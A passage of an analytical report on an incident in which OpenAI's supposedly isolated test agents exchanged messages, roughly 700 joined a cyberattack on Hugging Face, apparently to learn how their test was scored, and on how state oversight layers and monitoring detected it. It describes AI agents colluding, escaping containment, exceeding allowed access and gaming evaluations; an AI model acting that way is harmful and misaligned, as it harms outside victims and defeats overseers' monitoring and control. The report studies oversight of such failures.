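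In August OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, restricted internet access, tighter control over the files that contain its models, and much more computing power for monitoring the models' written reasoning. Fortune reports that the company also paused some internal work on a later model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, and said the cost and delay to its research were great. OpenAI's own measures have therefore probably burdened it more than any other consequence of the incidents so far.

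The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support part of OpenAI's defence. If several competent laboratories failed to contain their agents, the state will find it harder to show that OpenAI was unusually careless. But OpenAI could still have misled the public by promising constant oversight that it did not provide, even if its rivals' controls were no better.

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in reply to the argument that nobody could have expected it. Bonta notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Such general warnings are weak evidence that the company expected this particular failure. Any warning signs from the preceding months would be stronger evidence, if the state can prove that staff saw them.

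### Which layers produced new information

| Layer | What it added about OpenAI's incidents | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as victim | First public report of the July attack | Its own systems |
| OpenAI's disclosures | Its agents' responsibility, gaps in monitoring, further incidents | Company records |
| METR and Redwood Research | Detail on the agents' behaviour, cooperation and likely motives | Mainly transcripts from OpenAI |
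| Other outside researchers | More cases of unintended activity online | Apparently traces outside OpenAI |
| Attorney general | The count of more than 80 losses of control | OpenAI's answers |
| SB 53's incident reports | No known contribution | Company records |
| SB 53's published documents | No known part in detecting the attack | Company records |
| SB 53's whistleblower protection | No known contribution | Employees |
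| Compulsory outside audits | None, because no state duty was yet in force | Not applicable |

Hugging Face and the researchers who found activity online were the layers most clearly independent of OpenAI. Most of the others relied on the company's records, so the first premise, that the layers have different gaps, holds only in part. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. These findings went well beyond OpenAI's first announcement, but METR and Redwood had already had to point out gaps in the transcripts and could not rule out that something was still missing.

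The attorney general's number was new to the public, and OpenAI, which might have preferred not to publish it, had to answer to a state official. But the number has a similar weakness, because it will omit any incident that OpenAI overlooked. Independent checks of a sample, perhaps by asking the owners of affected systems for their logs, would reveal more than a second summary from the company.

Evidence on the second premise is better, at least for attacks on outsiders. An agent that enters another company's system can leave traces that its developer does not control. Hugging Face had such records, so it could expose a gap in OpenAI's monitoring without access to OpenAI. This resembles the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, except that nobody had set out to make a comparison. The first report did not need to identify the attacker, because once Hugging Face had described the attack publicly,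 OpenAI could compare the description with its own agents' activity. The order of events does not prove that OpenAI found the responsible agents this way.

Within three days of the attack's end, Hugging Face reported what it had seen, as the third premise requires. Other victims may be less willing to report, because news of a breach can worry customers. No employee tip is known, but staff may have raised concerns internally, filed confidential complaints, not known enough or been afraid to speak. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, though no court has tested that part of the complaint either. One of the three researchers the company dismissed in the autumn has described former colleagues as afraid to speak.

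It is still unknown whether a sanction will exceed the gain from lax testing. The state sued about four months after the attack, which is quick compared with the Volkswagen case. But its complaint drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, which may give other developers a reason to reveal less. They would have little choice about disclosing an attack that the victim has already announced, but more about a failure that stays inside the company.

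The fifth premise is that no easier route escapes every layer. The incidents tested it only indirectly, because the agents were not choosing targets to protect their developer. When an agent compromises only its developer's own systems, no outside victim can report it, so the public depends on the company's disclosures, an employee or an investigation that has already begun. OpenAI has promised to isolate its tests and restrict internet access, which should prevent some attacks on outsiders. But more of any future losses of control may then leave evidence only in OpenAI's own logs, and the state would need an evaluator with direct access to those logs to replace the warning that Hugging Face provided in July.
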